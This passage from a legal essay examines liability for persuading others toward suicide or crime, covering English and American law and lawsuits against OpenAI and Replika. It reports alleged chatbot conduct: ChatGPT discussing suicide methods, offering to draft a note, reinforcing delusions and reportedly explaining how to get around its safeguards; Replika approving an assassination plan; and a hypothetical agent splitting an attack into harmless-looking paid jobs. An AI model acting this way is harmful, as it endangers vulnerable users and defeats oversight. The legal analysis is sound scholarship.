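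Justice Anderson agreed that the two words had to be removed but thought that assistance required something more concrete, such as supplying materials. He warned that the ban might otherwise cover a book that describes suicide. The majority replied that the statute applied only to speech aimed at an individual. A Minnesota jury later convicted the organisation Final Exit of assisting a suicide. The case-summary site Midpage reports that the judge had told jurors that words directed to the victim could count as assistance, but that moral views and general comfort could not.

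The Minnesota rule punishes Melchert-Dinkel's practical instructions but not his false friendship or his promise to die alongside his victims. The instructions may have mattered a great deal in the case of Drybrough, who had practised the recommended method. Kajouji rejected them and followed her own plan, so it is much harder to say that Melchert-Dinkel gave her anything she needed, though his friendship may have influenced her. Carter's order to get back into the truck also fits the rule poorly, because by then Roy lacked only resolve.

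### Encouragement as an offence in England

Suicide was a crime in England until the Suicide Act 1961. Once Parliament abolished that crime, nobody could be an accessory to it, so section 2 of the Act made encouraging or helping a suicide a separate offence. Under the current version, a person commits the offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide or attempted suicide, and intending it to do so. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The defendant does not need to have a particular person in mind, so a post on a forum can be enough, and the prosecution does not have to prove that anyone attempted suicide.

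Section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023 applies the same approach to communications that encourage serious self-harm, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In July 2025, an English court sentenced Tyler Webb, who had urged a woman he met online to injure herself and then to kill herself. He was guilty of encouraging both even though she survived.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) will replace section 184 with a wider offence once the relevant provisions come into force. Under section 136 of the new Act, a defendant who is mistaken about the facts can still be guilty if his act would have been capable of encouraging self-harm had the facts been as he believed. For example, a man could commit the offence by urging someone he believes is a troubled teenager to harm herself, even if she is an undercover police officer. An internet provider does not commit the offence merely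 because someone sends a message through its service.

These offences would be too broad without the requirement of intention. A novel about suicide is capable of encouraging it, and so is a clumsy attempt to comfort a friend, but neither the novelist nor the person offering comfort normally wants anyone to die.

| Rule | What the persuader must do | Mental state | Must the words have contributed to a death? |
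|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts: manslaughter, as in *Carter* | Overpower a vulnerable person's will | Wanton or reckless | Yes, by causing it |
| Minnesota: assisting suicide | Give a particular person what they need, which can include instructions | Intention | Yes, by enabling it |
| England: Suicide Act 1961, section 2 | Do something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide | Intention | No |
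| England: Online Safety Act 2023, section 184 | Send, publish or otherwise communicate something capable of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm | Intention | No |

### Raine v. OpenAI

It would be difficult to prosecute anyone under these English offences for what a chatbot writes, because the chatbot is not a legal person and its developer is unlikely to want a user to die. Adam Raine's parents took a different route. Their son, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August they brought what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes as the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. (Another family was already suing Character.AI, and the judge in that case had let most of their claims proceed.)

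In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, an amended complaint not yet tested at trial, the Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that the chatbot told him his brother knew only the side of him that he chose to show, while it had seen everything. It allegedly discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, it allegedly asked him not to.

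Much of the complaint concerns decisions that OpenAI made before or during those conversations. The Raines allege that the company designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to foster dependence by giving it a lasting memory, a human-like manner and a tendency to agree with users. Early versions of ChatGPT refused to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024, according to the complaint, OpenAI replaced these refusals with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. It allegedly relaxed its rules again in February 2025. The Raines say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

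These allegations support claims for defective design and failure to warn, which the Raines bring both as strict product liability and as negligence. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it was not careless. California courts may find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Failure-to-warn claims concern dangers that the manufacturer knew about or could have discovered. None of these claims requires the family to prove that OpenAI, or ChatGPT, intended Adam to die.

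The Raines still have to prove causation, but they do not need to identify the sentence that persuaded Adam. In *Carter*, the judge had to decide whether one instruction overpowered Roy's will. The Raines can instead compare the chatbot Adam used with a safer one, such as a version that still refused to discuss self-harm, and argue that he would probably have lived if OpenAI had kept that version. They could also argue that the risk of suicide made the design defective, so Adam's own act should not relieve OpenAI of liability.

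OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*, the company said in its answer that Adam had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had asked people around him for help and they had ignored him.

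If Adam would have died anyway, the claim fails on factual causation. But his history could also help his parents, because a developer that knows vulnerable people use its product has more reason to guard against making them worse. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, although they count for little if the chatbot's surrounding replies undermined them.

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Metz that OpenAI also blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use. Under California product liability law, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will find that hard to show when a teenager discusses his despair with a chatbot, especially if the company had written instructions for such conversations.

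OpenAI could defeat the strict liability claims by showing that ChatGPT is a service, since strict product liability covers only products. American courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But the National Law Review describes two conflicting California decisions from 2023. A state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge examined the disputed features of social media platforms one at a time to see which resembled products. The negligence claims do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, because a careless service provider can also be liable.

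Other families have based civil claims partly on criminal law. Four of the suits against OpenAI rely on a California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) explains. The families use the statute to support negligence claims, under a doctrine that lets a court presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law. Because the statute covers only deliberate acts, these claims raise the question of intent, which product liability avoids.

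In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered about a dozen suits, including the Raines', to proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

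### The Soelberg suits

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. Both estates have sued OpenAI, hers in California state court and his in federal court. Both estates allege that the chatbot reinforced his delusion that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him.

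The same conversations raise different causation problems in the two suits. Adams did not choose to die, so her estate does not have to overcome the old rule about suicide. It must explain why OpenAI should pay for a killing that her son committed, and it could argue that his delusions kept his choice to kill her from being free and informed. His estate would have to overcome the suicide rule by relying on something like the exception for defendants who cause the mental state that leads to the suicide.

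OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He doubted that the state case would settle every issue. One reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and the risk that a user will attack someone may differ from the risk of self-harm. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

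### A rule that needs no proof of effect

The English offences could serve as a template for limiting AI influence, with a rule that forbids encouraging a specific harmful act, whether or not the encouragement works. A developer could apply such a rule to a transcript without knowing what happened to the user, and could test a system on simulated users in distress before releasing it. Nobody would have to work out whether the chatbot's replies contributed more to the harm than years of illness did. The user's free choice would be no excuse either, because the system would have broken the rule before the user decided anything.

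English law limits these offences by requiring intention, and a rule for AI systems would probably need a substitute. This could be an objective test of whether a reasonable reader of the whole conversation would take a reply as urging, approving or helping with suicide or self-harm. An offer to draft a suicide note would fail that test in almost any context. Asking a user directly whether he is thinking of suicide would rightly pass, since crisis counsellors routinely ask that question.

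The test would be harder to apply to the newest suit in the San Francisco group. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical discussions and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. According to the San Francisco Focal, he also alleges that it kept talking after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. A true account of how Seneca died is harmless in a history lesson, but a reasonable reader might see it as approval when the listener has just asked that question.

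The rule would not cover some harmful influence. If the allegations about Soelberg are true, ChatGPT could have reinforced his delusions for months without once suggesting violence. A chatbot could also draw a lonely teenager away from his family without mentioning self-harm in any reply.

Having such a rule also does not ensure that a system follows it. The Raines allege that OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT not to "encourage or enable self-harm", but that the company undermined this instruction by also telling the chatbot never to leave the conversation.

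## Soliciting, encouraging and helping another's crime

When a persuaded person commits a crime against someone else, English and American prosecutors rarely need to show that the persuader caused it, because they have three other ways to hold the persuader liable. Suppose a café owner asks her cook to burn down a rival's café. She commits the offence of solicitation by asking, even if he refuses. If he agrees and sets the fire, she is liable for the arson as an accessory. Suppose instead that she gives a courier a firebomb to deliver to the rival's kitchen and tells him the parcel contains spices. The courier is an innocent agent, and a court would treat the arson as her own act.

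### When asking is enough

Section 5.02 of the *Model Penal Code* makes it a crime to command, encourage or request another person to engage in specific criminal conduct, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating that crime. The café owner is guilty even though the cook refused, and she would be guilty even if she had put the request in a letter that never reached him. If she changes her mind, she has a defence only if she voluntarily talks him out of setting the fire or otherwise prevents it.

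The words "purpose" and "specific conduct" keep the offence narrow. If she grumbles that somebody ought to burn the place down, she probably does not intend the cook to do it. If she argues that arson is sometimes justified, she has not asked anyone to set a particular fire.

Some American legislatures have been more cautious than the Code. The federal solicitation statute covers only violent felonies and requires circumstances that strongly confirm the defendant meant what they said. The worry is that solicitation laws punish people for words before anyone has taken a step towards the crime. The usual answer is that a man who tries to hire a killer has made his aim clear, and the police should not have to wait until he finds one who accepts.

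The Serious Crime Act 2007 replaced England's old offence of incitement with three offences that cover both encouraging and assisting crime. Under the old law, if a burglar never carried out a planned break-in, someone who had urged him to do it was guilty, but someone who had lent him a van for it was not. Under section 44 of the Act, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, intending to encourage or assist it. Foreseeing that effect does not by itself amount to intending it. Under section 45, it is enough that the person believes the crime will be committed and that their act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers someone who believes that one of several crimes will follow but does not know which.

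Section 45 covers people whom the American rule leaves out. A shopkeeper who sells the cook petrol, believing the cook will use it to burn down the café, may only want the sale. That is not solicitation under the Code, but the shopkeeper could be guilty in England. Because the offence is so wide, section 50 gives a defence to anyone who acted reasonably. The government's explanatory notes give the example of a motorist who changes lanes to let a speeding driver past, knowing that this helps him to break the law.

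### Liability for the crime itself

An accessory is guilty of the crime that the other person commits. The Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 allows an English court to punish anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an offence as if they had committed it themselves.

Very little encouragement is enough to make someone guilty of another person's crime. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the prosecution argued that a man had either killed his wife or arranged for someone else to do it. The trial judge told the jury to imagine a killer who tells the husband his plan. If the husband patted him on the back or said "Oh goody", the husband would be guilty of murder. The Court of Appeal approved this direction.

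The prosecution also does not have to prove that the encouragement made any difference. The UK Supreme Court explained in *R v Jogee* (2016) that this would often be impossible to prove, for instance when several people encourage an attacker and no one can show that any particular person's encouragement had an effect. But the court accepted that encouragement can fade over time until it is only background to the crime.

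This rule is hard to defend in the extreme case. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence in England, so a husband who says "Oh goody" to a killer who has already made up his mind faces life imprisonment for a death he may have done nothing to bring about. The best argument for punishing him is that he chose to take the killer's side. A court could instead ask whether the encouragement was part of the killer's reason for acting, the relation Hart and Honoré described. That test would acquit the husband but convict someone who talked a reluctant man into killing. Requiring proof of causation would not be a good alternative, because on the reasoning in *Kennedy* even a very effective persuader does not cause what a free adult goes on to do.

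*Jogee* is better known for its ruling that an accessory must intend to encourage or assist the crime, and that foresight is only evidence of that intention. Ameen Jogee was at the front door of a house, armed with a bottle and urging on his friend Mohammed Hirsi, when Hirsi stabbed a man to death inside. For about 30 years, English courts had held that someone who joined in one crime was guilty of a further crime if they foresaw that their companion might commit it. The Supreme Court held that this rule was a mistake. At a retrial, the jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead of murder.

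A person can intend to help with a crime without wanting it to happen. Under *Jogee*, someone who supplies a weapon so that the buyer can commit a crime can be an accessory even if he does not care whether the buyer goes ahead. Many American courts require more. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *United States v. Peoni* (1938) that an accomplice must take part in the venture as something he wishes to bring about, and federal courts still quote him.

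### Using someone who does not know

A deceived person may carry out every act that a crime requires and still not be guilty of it. If the deceiver could be convicted only as an accessory, he could argue that there was no guilty person to help. Courts avoid this result by treating the deceived person as the deceiver's instrument. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a study of AI agents that recruit people for crimes, quotes a passage from Glanville Williams's textbook that compares the deceived person to a puppet.

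The classic example is *R v Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s. John Saunders wanted to kill his wife. His friend Archer advised him to use poison and supplied it, and Saunders gave it to her in a roasted apple. His wife, who knew nothing about the poison, ate a little and gave the rest to their small daughter. Saunders watched but did not stop the child from eating it, because he was afraid of giving himself away, and she died. Saunders was guilty of murdering his daughter, but Archer was not an accessory to that murder, because the judges thought the child's death too different from the killing he had advised.

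*R v Cogan and Leak* (1976) applied similar reasoning to a rape. Leak forced his wife to have sex with Cogan, who was drunk and believed that she consented. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction because of that belief, but upheld Leak's because he knew that she did not consent and had procured the act.

In such cases the persuader must have the mental state the crime requires, which for murder in England is an intention to kill or cause really serious harm. The persuasion also has to work, because there is no crime unless the deceived person acts.

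| Route | What the persuader must do | Mental state | Must the crime occur? | Must the persuasion have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitation: *Model Penal Code*, section 5.02 | Command, encourage or request specific criminal conduct | Purpose | No | No |
| England: Serious Crime Act 2007, section 44 | Do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime | Intention to encourage or assist | No | No |
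| England: Serious Crime Act 2007, section 45 | The same | Belief that the crime will happen and that the act will encourage or assist it | No | No |
| England: accessory | Actually encourage or assist the person who commits the crime | Intention to encourage or assist, knowing the essential facts | Yes | No, if the encouragement was still live |
| Innocent agency | Get a person who lacks guilt to carry out the criminal act | Whatever the crime itself requires | Yes | Yes |

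### How narrowly American courts read "encourage"

In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a criminal statute used the word "encourage" in its loose, everyday sense. Helaman Hansen had falsely told noncitizens that they could become US citizens if an American adopted them as adults, and he made nearly $2 million from more than 450 people. A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing a noncitizen to enter or live in the country unlawfully.

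Hansen argued that the law was so broad that it violated the First Amendment. Its literal wording could make it a crime for a grandmother to beg her grandson not to leave when his visa runs out. The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, giving it a narrower reading that would not cover her plea. Justice Barrett wrote that "encourage" and "induce" have long had a specialised meaning in criminal law, which covers only the purposeful solicitation or facilitation of specific acts that the defendant knows to be illegal.

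Justice Jackson objected in dissent that Congress had earlier removed words from the statute that would have supported this reading. She also doubted that the reading would reassure people who might be frightened into silence, since they would see only the law's broad wording. Courts could use Barrett's approach to save other loosely worded statutes, but it could not easily have saved Minnesota's ban on encouraging suicide, because solicitation requires an unlawful act and suicide is not one.

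### Civil claims against companies that help

Victims can sue those who knowingly help a wrongdoer, and the leading American cases concern companies that sell to the public. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit, and that their algorithms recommended its videos. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrong. The algorithms treated the group's videos like any others, and nothing connected the companies to this specific attack.

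Mexico's government made a similar claim in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). It said that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, and that some of the makers' designs appealed to the cartels. The Court ruled unanimously for the gun makers. Justice Kagan quoted Learned Hand's test and found that Mexico had described companies that were at most indifferent to the trafficking.

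The Court applied similar reasoning to copyright in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). A jury had ordered Cox, an internet provider, to pay record companies $1 billion because it kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way, not if it merely knew they were doing so. The record companies could prove intent only by showing that Cox had induced the infringement or tailored its service to it.

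AI developers will rely on these decisions, since they know in general terms that some of their users are planning crimes. But the comparison with *Taamneh* is imperfect because Twitter passed on messages that terrorists had written, whereas a chatbot composes its own reply to one person's request. A closer comparison may be the book *Hit Man*, which McHugh discusses in *When The AI Says To Kill*, an essay on whether AI can incite violence. James Perry followed at least 20 of the book's instructions when he murdered three people in 1993. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder. A federal appeal court let the case go to trial, and Paladin settled. For the purposes of that ruling, however, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book, a concession no AI developer is likely to make.

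### A chatbot that approved of an assassination

On Christmas Day 2021, guards caught Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he had come to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on the app Replika. According to Krook, he first told Sarai on 5 December that he was an assassin, and the chatbot replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". It also assured him that he would be able to do it. Chail pleaded guilty to several offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. In *R v Chail* (2023), a judge sentenced him to nine years.

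Krook argues that a human who had sent those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The messages went further than "Oh goody". Chail had begun planning before he downloaded the app, but that would not have protected a human Sarai from liability, because English law does not require proof that encouragement changed anything. Krook reads the judge's sentencing remarks as a finding that the chatbot's words were part of the reason Chail went ahead.

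Intention would have been the harder question. A human stranger who believed that Chail was acting out a fantasy could have called his plan wise without meaning to encourage a real attack, and would then have committed no offence. Sarai, his Replika chatbot, replied much as someone playing along would. An English court also could not apply the accessory rules to Sarai without first answering the separate question of whether a chatbot can intend anything.

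### AI agents that hire people

An AI agent with a payment card could organise a crime without persuading anyone to commit one. Krook describes how it could divide the plan into small paid jobs. In his example, a user manipulates an agent into organising a terrorist attack. The agent pays one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, a third to rent storage space, and others to find a major sporting event and buy tickets. Each job is legal, and nobody who does only one of them would have reason to suspect the rest. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents post jobs of this kind, though the real ones have been harmless, such as an offer to pay somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to the agent's user outside a club in Barcelona.

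Innocent agency deals well with this case as long as a guilty human is behind the plan. The people who bought the fertiliser and the tickets are in the same position as Saunders's wife, and the user who ordered the attack is responsible for what they did. A worker who guesses the truth and avoids asking is less protected, because a court may treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. Under section 5.02, a user who told an AI agent to find a killer could be guilty of solicitation before the agent had contacted anyone, because his instruction was designed to get the request to another person.

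The doctrine fails if no human intended the crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme, using hired people to register the company and run the meetings. The workers did not know that the scheme was illegal, and neither the user nor the developer intended it, so a court looking for a guilty person who directed the workers would find only software.

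Krook works through five scenarios of this kind, considering the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker in each. Only one of the 20 combinations has a clearly liable party, a user who sets out to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or should have done, and in nine there is none. These figures make the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of the nine involve the AI agent, which current law cannot punish in any scenario, and a victim needs only one of the other three parties to be responsible.

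English law is stricter than Krook suggests in one respect and more lenient in another. He writes that if a would-be robber changes his mind, people who helped him are not liable unless they also encouraged him. Since the 2007 Act came into force, they can be guilty if they intended to help or believed that the robbery would happen. Krook would also hold a user who ordered one crime liable for a bigger one if the user foresaw it as possible. That was the rule before *Jogee*, and the prosecution would now have to prove that the user intended to encourage or assist the bigger crime.

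To close the gap, Krook proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and creating an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Strict liability seems harsh on the workers, because someone paid a few dollars to carry a parcel knows much less about the plan than anyone else involved and would be the easiest person for the police to find.

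### Florida's criminal investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later, after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs of the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, the state opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites Florida law, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that is committed or attempted can be guilty as a principal. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His office demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten violence, its rules for reporting crimes to the police and lists of its managers.

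*Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. Even if this is right, it answers the claim that ChatGPT encouraged a crime more fully than the claim that it helped with one. A man who looks up train times for a bank robber has helped him, even though the timetable is public. The fact that information is public matters more as evidence of innocence, because people who give out such information usually don't know what it will be used for.

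The prosecution's main obstacle is likely to be proving intent. Florida's standard jury instructions require that an accomplice consciously intended the crime to take place, and that their words or acts encouraged or assisted it. To convict OpenAI, prosecutors would have to attribute that intention to a company whose employees had probably never heard of Ikner. Uthmeier himself seems to see a gap in the law, since in September 2026 he called for legislation to create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*).

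Florida is also suing OpenAI in a civil case that does not depend on accomplice liability. The suit, filed on 1 June, includes consumer-protection claims. A federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late September, the state asked for an order restricting OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

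### Foresight and the duty to warn

Victims of the Florida shooting have brought their own suits. In August 2026, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In another case, a woman alleges that the chatbot encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

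American law generally imposes no duty to warn people about someone else's violence. The main exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and two months later he did. The psychologist had alerted the campus police, but nobody had warned the woman. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court limited the duty to warn. A young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and the county released him without warning anyone. He killed a child, but the court held that the county was not liable because he had not threatened an identifiable victim.

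OpenAI's argument about foresight is weaker in the suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened a second one. McHugh writes that about a dozen employees thought her messages about gun violence contained a credible threat and suggested reporting her to the police. OpenAI's leaders decided the messages did not meet the company's criteria for a report.

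The families' central claim is that this decision was negligent. British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in September and also alleges that the leaders overruled their staff, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Negligence is a better claim for the claimants than aiding and abetting because they do not have to show that OpenAI wanted to take part in the attack. They still have to establish a duty. OpenAI could argue that it is not a therapist and that, under *Thompson*, it had nobody in particular to warn. The families can answer that a call to the police does not require a named victim. They must also prove causation. In California, the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. The answer may depend on what Canadian police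 would have done with a report months before the shooting.

A general duty to report would have its own drawbacks. Many people write about violence to a chatbot because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel, and a company that was liable for every missed threat would report many of them to the police. It would also have to read more private conversations.

Besides alleging that OpenAI failed to report Van Rootselaar, the claimants allege that ChatGPT engaged with her violent fantasies, which is closer to persuasion. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT also told her how to get around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If the conversations confirm this, the families will be able to argue that OpenAI's product made her more dangerous.

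In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting so that claimants could sue in British Columbia. It argued that the cases raise questions about the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret and ordered their release on 8 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*. Tactical advice and instructions for making weapons will stay sealed. Corley said a central issue in the litigation is ChatGPT's exchanges with someone who said she was a minor with mental health difficulties, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose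 Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Her order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

### Solicitation as a limit on an AI system

A developer could adapt these offences into a rule that an AI system must never request, encourage or assist a specific act that would be a crime. The rule would apply well before anyone was hurt, so Sarai would have broken it by approving of Chail's plan, before he reached the castle. A system could still discuss ideas, such as why some philosophers have defended assassinating tyrants, unless it was talking to someone who had picked out a target.

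The required mental state is difficult to adapt to AI. A rule that covered only systems whose purpose was to bring about the crime would miss a system that agrees with a would-be assassin because it agrees with everybody. Section 45 offers a better model. The rule could forbid any reply that would encourage or help a user to commit a crime when the conversation contains strong evidence that he means to commit it. The system could then tell a user what time of day a student canteen is busiest, but it would have to refuse if he had just described a plan to attack it.

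In *Taamneh* and *Cox*, the Supreme Court refused to hold companies liable for what they knew about their users, but those companies had general knowledge about millions of people. A chatbot receives the particular user's words, which makes it more like the shopkeeper whose customer has told him what the petrol is for. The two cases therefore don't seem to count against applying a standard based on belief to chatbots. That standard would need something like the English defence of acting reasonably, or a chatbot could not help a defence lawyer whose client intends to go on breaking the law.

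Developers could also apply innocent agency to AI agents that hire people, by treating whatever an unwitting worker does on an agent's instructions as the agent's own act. An agent that may not build a bomb would then be barred from having one built by dividing the work among ten unwitting people. The rule would apply whenever the worker does not know what the work is for, so it is wider than a ban on lying. The agent in Krook's example could recruit everyone it needs without telling any of them anything false. However, a reviewer would have to examine the whole plan, since each message would look harmless by itself.

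All these rules depend on what the criminal law forbids. They would not stop an AI system from persuading a patient to give up her medication or a widower to hand over his savings, because neither person would be committing a crime. They would forbid too much in countries where it is a crime to join a strike or criticise the government, because a system that helped a user do either would be assisting an offence. A developer would have to decide whose criminal law to follow, or draw up its own list of crimes serious enough to count.

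## Incitement and the protection of speech

A person who solicits a crime usually asks someone in particular to commit it, while a speaker at a rally may argue to a general audience that breaking the law is right. American law is much more lenient towards the second kind of persuasion, because the First Amendment protects political speech even when the speaker defends violence. Incitement is an exception, and the courts define it narrowly.

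### Three requirements for incitement

The definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally on an Ohio farm. Hooded men, some of them armed, burned a cross. Brandenburg said that if the government kept suppressing white people, there might have to be "some revengeance taken". An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 statute against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

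The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or law-breaking only if the speech is directed to producing lawless action, the action is imminent, and the speech is likely to produce it. The first requirement concerns the speaker's intention. Ohio's statute contained none of these requirements, so it criminalised mere advocacy of violence.

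Earlier courts had let governments punish far more speech. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the socialist leader Eugene Debs for a speech against the First World War, reasoning that the speech's natural and intended effect would be to obstruct recruiting. In 1951 it upheld the convictions of Communist leaders using Judge Learned Hand's formula, which weighs the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, against the loss of free speech. Under that formula a government can punish speech that has only a small chance of causing a revolution, because a revolution would be so serious. The *Brandenburg* test doesn't allow this, because it requires the result to be both likely and imminent, however terrible it would be.

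*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how hard the test is to meet. In 1970 police were clearing anti-war demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess, standing at the kerb, said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later" (or possibly "again"). He was convicted of disorderly conduct, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Two witnesses had testified that he did not seem to be addressing anyone in particular, so the majority thought he was not urging anyone to act. At worst, it said, he was advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time", which is not imminent, and there was no evidence that disorder was likely to follow. Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that a loud remark to a crowd that the police had just pushed off a street could well be a call to go back into it, and that the trial court had understood it that way.

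Charles Evers came closer to incitement. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had begun a boycott of white merchants in 1966 to press for equal rights. In April 1969, after police shot and killed a young black man, Evers told several hundred people that if any of them went into the "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants sued, and a Mississippi judge held Evers, the civil rights organisation NAACP and many others liable for more than $1.25 million.

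The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) reversed that judgment. Evers was plainly addressing his audience, and the justices accepted that some of them might have heard an invitation to violence. But the trial judge had not found that any violence followed the speech. If violence had followed, the Court said, there would have been a substantial question whether Evers was liable. He could also have been liable if he had authorised particular attacks, or if other evidence had shown that he gave specific instructions for them. The Court therefore judged the danger of the speech partly by what happened afterwards, which a speaker cannot know when deciding what to say.

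Suppose a fire has killed five workers at a factory, and that night 60 people gather outside the owner's house, some carrying iron bars. A former foreman climbs onto a car, points at the front door and tells them to break it down and beat the owner before the police arrive. His speech meets the test because he wants them to attack, the attack would begin within minutes, and an angry, armed crowd is likely to do what he urges. If he told them to come back and do it one day, the attack would not be imminent. If his only listeners were three amused passers-by, it would not be likely. If he was being sarcastic and was horrified when the crowd surged forward, he did not intend it.

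### Why the speaker's intention matters

The sarcastic foreman would escape liability for incitement even though his words did as much damage as a sincere speech would have. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) explains why the law accepts this. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including one that told her to die. She was so frightened that she cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him under an objective standard, which required only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state also had to prove he was at least reckless about whether others would take his messages as threats of violence.

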